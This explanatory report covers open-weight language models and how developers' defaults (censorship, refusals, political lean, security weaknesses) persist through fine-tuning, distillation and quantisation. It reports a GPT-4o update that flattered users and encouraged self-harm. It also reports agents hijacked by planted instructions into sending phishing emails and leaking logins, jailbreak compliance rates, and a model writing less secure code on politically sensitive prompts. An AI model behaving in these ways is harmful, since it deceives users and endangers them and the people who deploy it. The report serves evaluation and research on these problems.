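# Open-weight AI models: how developers' defaults spread downstream, and how governments respond

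## What is released when a developer publishes a model's weights?

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download and run. Most of the models in this report are large language models, the programs that take in and produce text in chatbots and coding assistants. Some developers, such as Anthropic, keep their models closed, running them on computers they control and selling access. Others publish the model itself as a set of files. Meta did this with Llama, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba with R1 and Qwen, and OpenAI with gpt-oss in August 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimated in February that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones.

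The files contain mostly numbers. A language model is a neural network, made of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. A small model has a few billion weights; GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, had 175 billion. An algorithm sets the weights during training. The network makes a prediction, software measures the error, and the algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating the process billions of times. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the model uses them to compute every answer from the user's text.

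### From predicting text to answering questions

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the network processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books, code and forums, and learns to predict the next one. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it yields a base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, or instruct model. People write sample answers for the model to imitate. Raters also compare answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. The developer then trains the first model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

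Base models and post-trained models can respond very differently to the same request. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave the example of asking a model to explain the Moon landing to a 6-year-old. GPT-3, a base model, might turn to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it predicts what text would come next on a web page. InstructGPT, which is GPT-3 after post-training, replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

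Recent base models behave much the same way. For the University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026), faculty asked the base version of Ministral-3-8B, a small model from the French company Mistral, to list three causes of World War I. The model produced what looks like a page from a homework-help site, with user names, ID numbers and timestamps from 2013.

A base model already has much of the knowledge it needs to answer questions. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka points out that if a prompt ends with "Question: What is the capital of France? Answer:", a base model may well continue with "Paris", since text on the web often follows that pattern. On his account, pretraining supplies most of the ability and the facts, and post-training changes how the model selects and presents them. OpenAI gave a similar account of its own work in *Aligning language models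 to follow instructions* (2022). It said that post-training had used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining and could teach the model little that was new, yet its raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of the full GPT-3. Post-training does the most to set a model's manner and refusals, but it takes so much less computing power and data than pretraining that outsiders can afford to repeat it.

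### Three places where a behaviour can sit

A chatbot is a product whose behaviour can come from the model's weights, a system prompt or filters. The weights hold what the model learned in training. A system prompt is text that the company running the chatbot places before the user's message, usually out of the user's sight. It can include instructions to be brief, speak as a bank's assistant or give no medical advice. Filters are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs and block or replace some of them.

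DeepSeek's chatbot had a visible filter, according to *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot* (Meyer, 2025). When asked about Tiananmen Square, it began writing an account of the 1989 massacre, then replaced it with a stock apology. A much smaller version running on a MacBook, without DeepSeek's servers, answered the question. It still declined to say whether Xi Jinping had done anything bad, though it answered the same question about Donald Trump, so some of the restrictions were in the weights.

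Only the weights are certain to be included in a download. A developer can publish a recommended system prompt or a filter alongside them, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that anyone who holds the model can trivially disable such external tools. Testing the developer's app is therefore a poor way to test the model that other companies build on. The app may be more censored than the weights, as DeepSeek's was, or safer than the weights if it relies on a filter.

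In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) argues that post-training changes the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills, so it is not a separate layer that can be removed to reveal a neutral core. The base model is not neutral either, because its pretraining text has its own norms and omissions. Lin describes DeepSeek-R1's censorship as a substantial part of what the model learned, but says others can partly edit it.

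### What counts as a default

A default is what a model does when the deployer, the company or agency running it inside a product, has given no instructions about a subject. A bank that builds a customer-service assistant will write instructions about accounts and cards but probably not about Taiwan, so a customer who asks about Taiwan gets the developer's default.

Refusals are the easiest defaults to notice, such as when a model declines to explain how to build a weapon, or will criticise one president but not another. Political framing is harder to spot because the model still answers, and the answer may read well. Testers at NIST, the US standards agency, measured how often Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with talking points of the Chinese Communist Party. It agreed about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English, so a deployer who checked the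 model only in English would have missed most of the agreement.

The opinions and cultural assumptions in a model's answers come partly from the pretraining text and partly from the people who write and rate sample answers. OpenAI acknowledged in 2022 that InstructGPT, which it had trained to follow instructions in English, was "biased towards the cultural values of English-speaking people". The University of New Mexico faculty argue more generally that a model's standard for a polite or helpful reply reflects a particular workforce of raters and the circumstances they work in. Chatbots also tend to use headings and numbered lists because raters liked them.

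Language ability depends heavily on the mix of languages in the training text, and Bengio and colleagues report that current systems perform worse in languages that are less common in it. A deployer can use a system prompt to adjust the other defaults, for example by asking for a different tone or a more balanced account of a dispute, but no system prompt will make a model fluent in a language that its training text barely contained.

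Security behaviour covers how well a model resists attack and how safe the code it writes is. It matters more when the model works as an agent that can send email or run programs, because an attacker can plant instructions in material the agent reads. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, tested this in a simulated environment. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model in the study, were on average 12 times more likely than agents on US frontier models to follow malicious instructions, and hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away login details. The result calls for some caution, partly because the US government presented the study as a contest between American and "adversary" AI. Several of the American models, including GPT-5 and Opus 4, are also closed, and outsiders cannot tell how much of a closed model's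 resistance comes from its weights and how much from the protections around them. The gap is large enough to take seriously, but the figure of 12 is a weak guide to how the weights alone compare.

### How other people change a released model

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, usually a small amount compared with the original training data. It can adjust every weight, or leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of added ones, as the popular method LoRA does. Raschka stresses that this choice is separate from what the model learns from the new data. People fine-tune models to draft legal documents, take medical notes, work in a minority language or change a developer's defaults. According to the article *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, the American search company Perplexity had human experts identify around 300 topics, trained DeepSeek-R1 on curated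 questions and answers, and released the more forthcoming result as R1 1776.

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. DeepSeek used outputs from its R1 model to train small versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, and the model on Meyer's laptop was one of these. Its weights therefore started as Alibaba's or Meta's, but part of its behaviour came from DeepSeek. When such a model declines a question about Xi, the refusal could have come from the original model or from R1's outputs, and finding out which would require testing the original Qwen or Llama. Because distillation needs only the teacher's outputs, a company can also distil a rival's closed model if it can collect enough answers.

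Quantisation stores each weight at lower numerical precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Eight billion weights take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but only 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The rounding changes the weights slightly but involves no further training. The University of New Mexico faculty ran Ministral's instruct version at 16 bits instead of its native 8 and judged that the difference did not meaningfully affect quality. They were judging the general quality of a few answers, and borderline refusals might be more sensitive to a change in precision.

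A derivative is any model that someone makes from another model's weights, whether by fine-tuning, quantising or merging, which combines the weights of several models into one. A derivative can also be the starting point for another. One person might fine-tune R1 1776 on contracts, another might quantise the result, and a software firm might then sell it to customers who have never heard of DeepSeek. Casper and colleagues observe that open-weight models often pass through many such stages in several countries, that a single participant can introduce harmful behaviour along the way, and that accountability becomes difficult to establish. Under this definition, DeepSeek's small distilled models are derivatives of Qwen and Llama, not of R1. People wanted them because of R1, however, so a record that traced only weights would omit DeepSeek's influence.

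### Open weights and open source

Most open-weight models are not open source, although news reports often use the term for all of them. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that places few demands on users. Meta publishes Llama's weights and the code to run the model, but not the code to train it, and the licence restricts use. The research collaboration BigScience released more for its model BLOOM, including the weights, data and code, but still limited what people may do with it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about which components a model must include to count as open source.

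Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) sets a demanding standard for openness, which requires the training code, the tooling, and either the training data or a thorough, auditable account of it. James Landay, the institute's director, calls weights on their own "open distribution" and says that nearly all American and Chinese labs stop there. Outsiders studying defaults can use the weights to measure a model's political framing as often as they like, but without the data and the instructions to raters, they can only guess where that framing came from or whether anyone intended it.

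### What the developer gives up and what users gain

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can see how customers use it, cut off those who break the rules, and change the model for everybody at once. Casper and colleagues show how release affects these powers by comparing two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that it now flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI can't do that for everyone using gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when the paper appeared. A hosting site such as Hugging Face, where developers share models, can remove the files, which will stop many casual users but won't affect copies that people already have. The developer can also publish a better version, but it cannot make anyone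 install it.

Once users have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can take the model away from them. Stanford HAI recounts that a US Commerce Department order in 2026 forced Anthropic to take two closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline. A company running downloaded weights on its own machines would still have had a working model. Running a model this way also helps with privacy, because a hospital or law firm need not send its records to anyone. The privacy benefit depends on having the hardware, however. The full R1 is too large for a consumer laptop, and a firm that rents space in someone else's data centre has to trust the data centre's operator instead of the developer.

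Cost is another reason people want open weights. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most universities, small firms and speakers of less common languages can realistically only adapt someone else's model or do without. Outsiders can also examine the models they download. The release of R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier and let researchers separate the behaviour in the weights from the filters on DeepSeek's site, which they cannot do with a closed model. Bengio and colleagues caution that wider access makes it more likely that someone will find a flaw but does not guarantee it.

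One concern for policymakers is that defaults nobody downstream wanted will persist because nobody looked for them, as with the bank that never thought to test its assistant on Taiwan. Another is that people will deliberately remove safeguards that nearly everyone else wanted, as they have already done by fine-tuning thousands of open-weight text models. Training methods that made weights harder to alter would help protect safeguards, but they might also make it harder for deployers to correct slanted answers or unwarranted refusals.

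## Which defaults have been found in released models?

Researchers usually look for defaults by asking many models the same questions, often in several languages, and comparing the answers. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) ran one of the broadest comparisons in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*. They asked 14 models from the US, France, Israel, China and Russia to describe 2,371 political figures in the six official UN languages, and analysed about 156,000 answers.

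Noels and colleagues divided censorship into two kinds. Hard censorship is a refusal, which can be an error message, a stock reply or a sentence in which the model declines. Soft censorship is an answer that leaves out something important, such as a description of Stalin with no mention of genocide accusations. They use the word "censorship" without implying intent, because outsiders usually can't tell whether anyone wanted the model to behave that way.

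Only about 3% of the answers were refusals, but some models refused more often in certain languages or about people from certain countries. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about anyone else. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often about people from the US and other developed countries. Noels and colleagues conclude that providers mainly tailor censorship to their home audience, but many of the models showed no such pattern, and DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often in Arabic, not Chinese. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but left a lot out of its answers, so counting only refusals would make it look fairly open.

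The results for omissions are less reliable than those for refusals because there is no agreed list of what a description of a politician should contain. The researchers instead counted an omission only when a model left out something that at least 80% of the models mentioned. They warn that their mostly Western panel may make other models look worse than they are. The threshold can also hide censorship. With 14 models, at least 12 have to mention an alleged crime before its absence counts, so the method can never record an omission that all three Chinese models share. In English, the models reached that level of agreement for only 9 of the 57 political figures born in China.

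### What Chinese law asks of developers

Chinese developers have a legal reason to restrict political answers. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the main rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Article 17 requires providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the internet regulator before opening the services to the public. In 2024, 238 services did so. The regulator also audits models by asking them politically sensitive questions. In a campaign between April and July 2025, it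 reported that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their blocking of political content.

A company could meet some of these demands with filters on its own service. But the Measures also require lawful training data and call for retraining to prevent illegal content, and both change the weights. A developer that publishes the same weights it uses at home will therefore export some of the restrictions, even if it doesn't want to influence foreigners.

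Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times. They took the topics from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked pages of Chinese Wikipedia. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%, while no American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. Unlike a refusal, an inaccurate answer doesn't show the user that something is missing. One Chinese model, for example, described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

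Pan and Xu then checked whether something other than regulation could explain the gap. If Chinese training text alone were the cause, the models should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. They did refuse more often in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. The Chinese models also refused far less often on 30 less sensitive topics, which weak engineering or general caution would not easily explain. ChatGLM, the only one of the four released before the Measures took effect, had the lowest refusal rate. That fits the regulatory explanation, but ChatGLM is a single model with academic origins, and Pan and Xu say that their study does not establish cause.

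Pan and Xu's sample is also getting old. They compiled the questions in June 2023, and three of the four Chinese models date from that year. They chose topics that Chinese censors care about, so the 36% figure for DeepSeek doesn't show how often an ordinary user will meet a refusal. But some restrictions affect unexpected topics. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because inscriptions near it praise Mao Zedong. *DeepSeek for healthcare* describes a more serious case. Asked about lead poisoning in Shaanxi province, DeepSeek supported suppressing the parents who protested and restricting press coverage. A hospital that tested a model only on medical knowledge would probably not find this.

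### Comparing a model's reasoning with its answer

DeepSeek-R1 writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, which gives researchers another way to look for omissions. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) took 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives material censored in China, and asked R1 in Chinese to comment on each one. They used DeepSeek's own API, which lets other companies' software use the model DeepSeek hosts.

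R1 returned an error or a blank reply for 12 topics (1.9%). For another 72 (about 11%), its reasoning addressed the topic but its final answer contained none of the topic's keywords. Neither problem occurred with 20 comparison topics, such as the blockage of the Suez Canal. The answers tended to drop references to transparency, government accountability and civic mobilisation.

The result suggests that R1 has often learned the relevant information but omits it. It is less useful for predicting what a downloaded copy would do, because the answers came from DeepSeek's servers, which might have influenced them. The test also cannot separate a reaction to censored subjects from a reaction to Chinese ones, because the sensitive prompts asked about a "social issue in China" and the comparison prompts did not mention China.

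### Changing only the country

Chinese and American models differ in size, training data and general caution as well as in origin, so comparisons between them always leave some doubt. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided much of this problem by comparing each model with itself. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as organising a petition, and made three versions of each. One named Chinese cities, one named cities in a foreign democracy and one used invented places. The versions differed only in the place names and the noun for the government.

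| Models, tested in English | Refused: China | Refused: foreign democracy | Refused: invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models (Llama and Qwen) | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Moonshot AI's Kimi offered a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the request named Chinese cities instead, it declined to give the same help and pointed the user to official channels. General caution can't explain the difference, because the model and the task were the same.

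The American models also became more restrictive when the request concerned China, though the change was much smaller. They may have learned Chinese restrictions from their training text, or they may treat a petition in China as dangerous for the person organising it. These explanations are very different politically, but the experiment cannot distinguish between them by counting refusals.

Liu and colleagues also found that the Chinese models refused 60% of requests for help organising people, compared with 33% of requests for help expressing an opinion. When the activity supported the government, they still refused 54% and 24%, respectively. Earlier research found that censors on Chinese social media similarly removed posts that could bring people together but often left criticism of the government alone. The models were less selective than those censors, since they refused 42% of requests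 that criticised a government without organising anyone. Yet three of the four models took part fully in a separate classification test, and they correctly labelled such criticism as non-mobilising 95% of the time.

In the same study, Liu and colleagues also tested whether the gap between Chinese and American models was larger for harmful political requests than for other harmful requests of similar severity. The estimated difference was 18 percentage points, but this could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.24), and it disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini. The evidence that Chinese models restrict requests about China is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they restrict politics in general. Rewording requests also often got around the refusals, so frequent refusals are not necessarily hard to bypass.

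The study counted blocks by a provider's platform as refusals, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge they cannot separate the effects of the weights from those of the systems around them. The gap found in the two small open-weight models suggests that some of the behaviour is in the weights, but the published average combines an American model with a Chinese one.

### Taiwan and the choice of language

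In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan, in both English and Traditional Chinese, the script used there. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, did most of the scoring himself. To pass, an answer had to acknowledge the sovereignty of the Republic of China (Taiwan's official name) without being evasive or using phrases such as "inalienable part".

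GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini passed all ten questions in both Chinese and English, and DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Max passed none. Among the other models, the developer's country only partly predicted the score. The French model Mistral Large 3 passed four questions in Chinese and three in English, fewer than the Chinese model MiniMax M2, which passed five and six. An answer that described Taiwan's status as disputed and fairly explained both sides could fail this test. The benchmark measures agreement with a particular position on Taiwan, which is useful to a Taiwanese ministry choosing a model but is not a general measure of accuracy.

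The evidence is too thin to support Ko's bolder suggestion that DeepSeek Chat's developer may have trained it to spread Chinese government narratives to foreigners. The model passed five questions in Chinese and only one in English. The whole difference comes from four questions, and Ko's p-value of 0.046 relies on an approximation meant for larger samples. The exact version of the same test gives 0.125. Ko also says that 15 of the 17 models were inconsistent between languages, but his own results show identical pass and fail patterns for five, which leaves 12.

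Other tests suggest the opposite. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that in US government tests, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading Chinese Communist Party talking points in 12% of its Chinese answers and 5% of its English ones. Kimi K2 Thinking showed the same pattern. The Chinese script used might explain some of the disagreement between tests. Noels and colleagues cite earlier work in which Western models avoided topics banned in China when prompted in Simplified Chinese, the mainland script, but not in Traditional Chinese.

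The form of a restriction can also change with the language. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models deflected in 23% of their political answers, compared with 2% in English, either by pointing users to official channels or by hedging so heavily that the answer was little help. The gap in outright refusals between requests about China and requests about other countries was 42 points smaller in Chinese than in English. It was still smaller when the researchers counted deflections along with refusals, so the switch from refusing to deflecting doesn't fully explain the difference.

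### The political lean of Western models

Studies of Western models have mostly looked for political leanings. In *The political preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 conversational models, and most of the models scored left of centre on most of the questionnaires. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on open-weight models with the Wahl-O-Mat, an online tool from Germany's federal agency for civic education. Users respond to 38 statements on current issues and see how closely their answers match each party's.

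The researchers told each model to answer only yes, neutral or no. They then combined its agreement with each party in the German parliament into a score between far left and far right. Every model scored left of centre. The average distance from the centre was 9% for models with 7 or 8 billion weights, 14% for those with 32 billion and 22% for the largest. Meta's newer Llama 3 models were about 3 points further left than their Llama 2 equivalents.

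These numbers are hard to interpret. The scale follows the order in which parties sit in parliament, which puts the Greens exactly in the centre, so a model that agreed only with the Greens would count as perfectly centrist. The answers also changed with the language. One model, S1, gave 21 neutral answers in German and none in English. Across all the models, translating the statements moved the score by an average of 3.5 points, more than the difference between the two generations of Llama. A forced answer to an abstract statement may also have little to do with how the model would summarise a pension reform.

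Exler and colleagues concluded that a model's country of origin had no significant influence, but their test is weak evidence because it compared only two models, both derived from the same Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen. American developers made the "American" model, S1, by fine-tuning Qwen. The Chinese model was DeepSeek-R1, and the only 32-billion-weight version of it that DeepSeek released was also built on Qwen.

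In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 prominent people and judged how favourable each description was. Favourability varied with the region where the model was developed and the language of the prompt. American models also differed significantly from one another on progressive values, and Chinese models aimed at domestic users differed from those aimed at international ones. A deployer who replaces one American model with another may therefore change its product's political leanings without noticing.

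Western models can also acquire Chinese restrictions from their training text. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* describes a classifier that distinguished sanitised from unsanitised Chinese text with 91% accuracy, and reports evidence of censorship bias in every model evaluated. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that state-controlled media appears in training data and can make models portray the institutions it promotes more favourably. Fortune (2026) notes that recent work of this kind does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Chinese-speaking users of American chatbots can encounter this bias even if no one intended it.

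### What US government testers found

The closest thing to a public test of the weights that deployers download is the set of evaluations by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. CAISI's September 2025 evaluation found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American reference models did, NIST reported. According to TechRepublic, CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights locally, so filters on DeepSeek's own service could not have caused the result. The rates were still fairly low. In English, DeepSeek V3.1's rate was 5%, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models, and the gap was wider in Chinese.

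CAISI also tested jailbreaking, in which a user words a request to get round a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. Several of the American models were closed, which weakens this comparison as it did the hijacking tests.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published in December 2025, used a larger set of political questions than the September evaluation, so their scores are not comparable. In Chinese, Kimi was about as censored as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested, but it was only minimally censored in Spanish and Arabic.

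The evaluations published in 2026 cover politics less fully. For NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May, testers ran the weights themselves on cloud computers, using the settings DeepSeek recommends. V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had evaluated at that point. The testers measured its cost and its capabilities, including mathematics, but reported no results on security or on its answers to political questions, such as those about Xinjiang.

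CAISI's later assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did cover safeguards and security. NIST reports that GLM-5.2 would help with developing cyber exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American reference models. But it may be more robust against hijacking and jailbreaking than the other Chinese open-weight models that CAISI had evaluated, so DeepSeek's poor security results in 2025 don't necessarily hold for Chinese models in general.

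### Political words and insecure code

In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China but unrelated to the programming task. About 19% of its code had serious vulnerabilities without such terms, compared with about 27% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused to write code for the religious movement Falun Gong in nearly half of the attempts, sometimes after planning the program in its reasoning.

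CrowdStrike ran the published weights, so DeepSeek's servers were not involved. It suggested that training the model to follow Chinese content rules had taught it negative associations with certain words, which then affected unrelated work. This explanation is plausible but unproven. CrowdStrike did not claim that DeepSeek had set out to sabotage anyone. It sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results about code.

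No independent replication appears to have been published, though anyone with enough hardware could attempt one fairly easily by running the same weights. A replication should test words that are sensitive in other countries as well as in China. Until one is published, the finding is a good reason to check code that R1 generates for vulnerabilities, as a careful company would with any model's code, but not to assume that later DeepSeek models behave the same way.

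### Choosing a neutral standard

The result of a political bias test can depend on what the model is compared with. CAISI counts how often a model agrees with the Chinese government's narratives. Its political score doesn't count misleading claims from Washington, so a model that repeated many of them could still score well. The same problem arises when developers assess their own models. Fortune notes that Anthropic reported a 94% score for Claude on its own test of political even-handedness. Because Anthropic wrote the test, it also decided what counts as even-handed.

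Some questions, such as whether Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist, are matters of fact, so there is no need to agree on a neutral answer. Where people disagree about values, researchers can check whether a model treats similar cases alike, as Liu and colleagues did by changing only the country. Their method would work just as well for testing whether an American model is more willing to criticise Iran's government than the US government, without anyone having to specify the correct amount of criticism.

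Prompt wording remains a problem for all of these methods. Pan and Xu point out that a model might respond differently to a question about Ai Weiwei if the prompt calls him an artist instead of a pro-democracy activist. They used the same wording for every model, which makes the comparison fair but does not show how each model would respond to other wordings. Phrasing alone is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 86% against 24%, particularly when it appears across dozens of requests, but it could easily explain a difference of three points on a left-right scale.

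Published tests also miss some of what users experience. In manual checks, Pan and Xu found that services sometimes deleted whole conversations, and they say accounts might also be suspended after repeated sensitive questions. Those measures are part of the hosted service, not the model. A bank deciding whether to use a downloaded model would learn more by testing the copy it intends to run, with its own system prompt, on realistic questions in each language its customers speak.

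## Do defaults survive fine-tuning, distillation and compression?

The copy of a model a bank downloads may have been through several rounds of fine-tuning, distillation or compression by quantisation. Each step can remove some defaults, leave others unchanged and add new ones. Most of the research so far concerns political leanings and refusals on Chinese topics, so what happens to other defaults is much less certain.

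### Political lean in base and instruct models

Developers of open-weight models often publish both a base model and an instruct model, and a company can build its product on either. If political leanings come from post-training, starting from the base model should avoid most of them.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, tested this on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Falcon 3, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. They asked both versions of each model to answer policy questions as a US voter would. The questions came from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of American voters, whose answers the researchers used to build a left-right scale. On the 2022 scale, strong Democrats averaged about −3 and strong Republicans about +4.2.

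| Model | Leftward shift from base to instruct, 2022 questions | Same, 2024 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 points | 3.0 points |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 points | 2.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 point | 1.6 points |

The base models mostly scored close to voters who favoured neither party. Llama's base model was already fairly liberal on the 2022 questions, so it had less far to move. After post-training, all three models were near the average strong Democrat. Models from China, the United Arab Emirates and the US ended up in almost the same position on American politics, which looks more like a by-product of similar post-training than a choice by each developer.

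These three base models scored near the middle because they gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, not because each answer was moderate. Base models are also hard to survey. The researchers dropped a fourth, Mistral Nemo, because it chose the first option listed on every question. The other three mostly kept their answers when the order of the options changed.

Other tests give conflicting results on how much post-training matters. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) collected 88,110 responses from 11 models, including older versions of Falcon, Llama and Mistral. The instruct models generally leaned further left, but their scores often changed with the prompt. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used 20 role-play scenarios and found almost no difference between a Qwen base model and its instruct version, which scored 25.7 and 26.1 respectively on a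 scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal).

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, traced the lean back to pretraining. They sampled the training data of three open models and found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every dataset. The models' positions on eight policy issues correlated strongly with the positions in their training text (r = 0.88). Most base models already showed this pattern, and it persisted through post-training. But the claim about persistence depends on OLMo 3 alone, the only one of the three models for which the researchers had post-training data and intermediate versions.

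These results would fit together if pretraining gave models a weak lean that post-training made stronger and more consistent. Aldahoul and colleagues did find that the instruct models were far more consistent from one question to the next than the base models.

Starting from a base model may therefore help a builder avoid some of the developer's politics, but the builder must then post-train it on data that has its own political lean. In the data used to teach OLMo 3 to follow instructions, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 6.3 to 1, compared with 1.8 to 1 in its main pretraining data. A company that post-trained a model on a public dataset like this one could easily reproduce the lean it had hoped to avoid.

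### What a student model learns from its teacher

DeepSeek trained its six distilled versions of Qwen and Llama on about 800,000 samples from R1. If training on R1's outputs passes on its censorship, these models should be censored too.

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored. They chose sensitive topics from the China Digital Times archive, then gathered questions about them from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They discarded any question that one of three American models flagged as harmful. R1 refused only about 3% of the prompts outright. For the rest, it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China.

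DeepSeek's six distilled models censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of the same prompts. Most of these prompts were about the Tiananmen Square massacre. The researchers think a few censored answers may have slipped into the training data.

They then added censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 reasoning examples and trained a small Qwen model on the mixture. With 30 such answers, the model censored 95.5% of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its scores on three reasoning tests barely changed, so a company checking only those would have missed the problem. With ten answers, the censorship rate was 82%, or 98.5% if all ten contained the same standard refusal. The model also began to censor other sensitive Chinese topics that were not in the added data.

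Distillation can therefore transmit censorship very efficiently, but only if the training data contains it. A company would probably pick up very little censorship by distilling R1's answers to maths problems, but could pick up a lot by distilling its general conversation. However, the 30 answers made up about 3% of the data in this experiment, and the same number might have no effect among 800,000.

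The low rates in DeepSeek's own distilled models are also in dispute. Naseh and colleagues found a censorship rate of only 0.15% in the largest of the six, a 70-billion-weight model that DeepSeek built on Llama. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested the same model with a program that gets a model to list subjects it will not discuss, then checks each one with ordinary requests. DeepSeek's version refused to discuss human rights, Tibet and the Chinese political system, while Meta's original Llama discussed all three.

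Differences in method may explain part of the gap. Rager and colleagues searched for refusals, and counted a topic as refused if the model declined at least half of six requests about it. Naseh and colleagues asked every model a fixed list of questions. But both studies covered Taiwan and Tiananmen, so method seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. The distilled model that Meyer ran on a laptop also declined a question about Xi Jinping. Deployers shouldn't rely on the 0.15% figure without testing their own copy.

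R1's writing habits pass to other models more reliably than its censorship does. Reasoning models often write "wait" when they reconsider a step. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) compared how often models used the word before and after training. Qwen2.5-32B almost never used it, but the version DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs used it 3.25 times per 1,000 tokens. Other developers trained Qwen base models by rewarding correct answers, without giving them another model's reasoning to copy. Those models became much better at maths but did not pick up the word.

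Traces of R1 can also survive further training by others. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) examined 12 models that various groups had made from two of DeepSeek's distilled models, and all 12 still showed R1's characteristic response patterns. Such patterns are more likely to pass on than censorship is, because they appear in the teacher model's answers on almost any subject.

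A student can even acquire a trait that is invisible in its training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything but the numbers and trained another copy of the original model on them. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal much more often than before.

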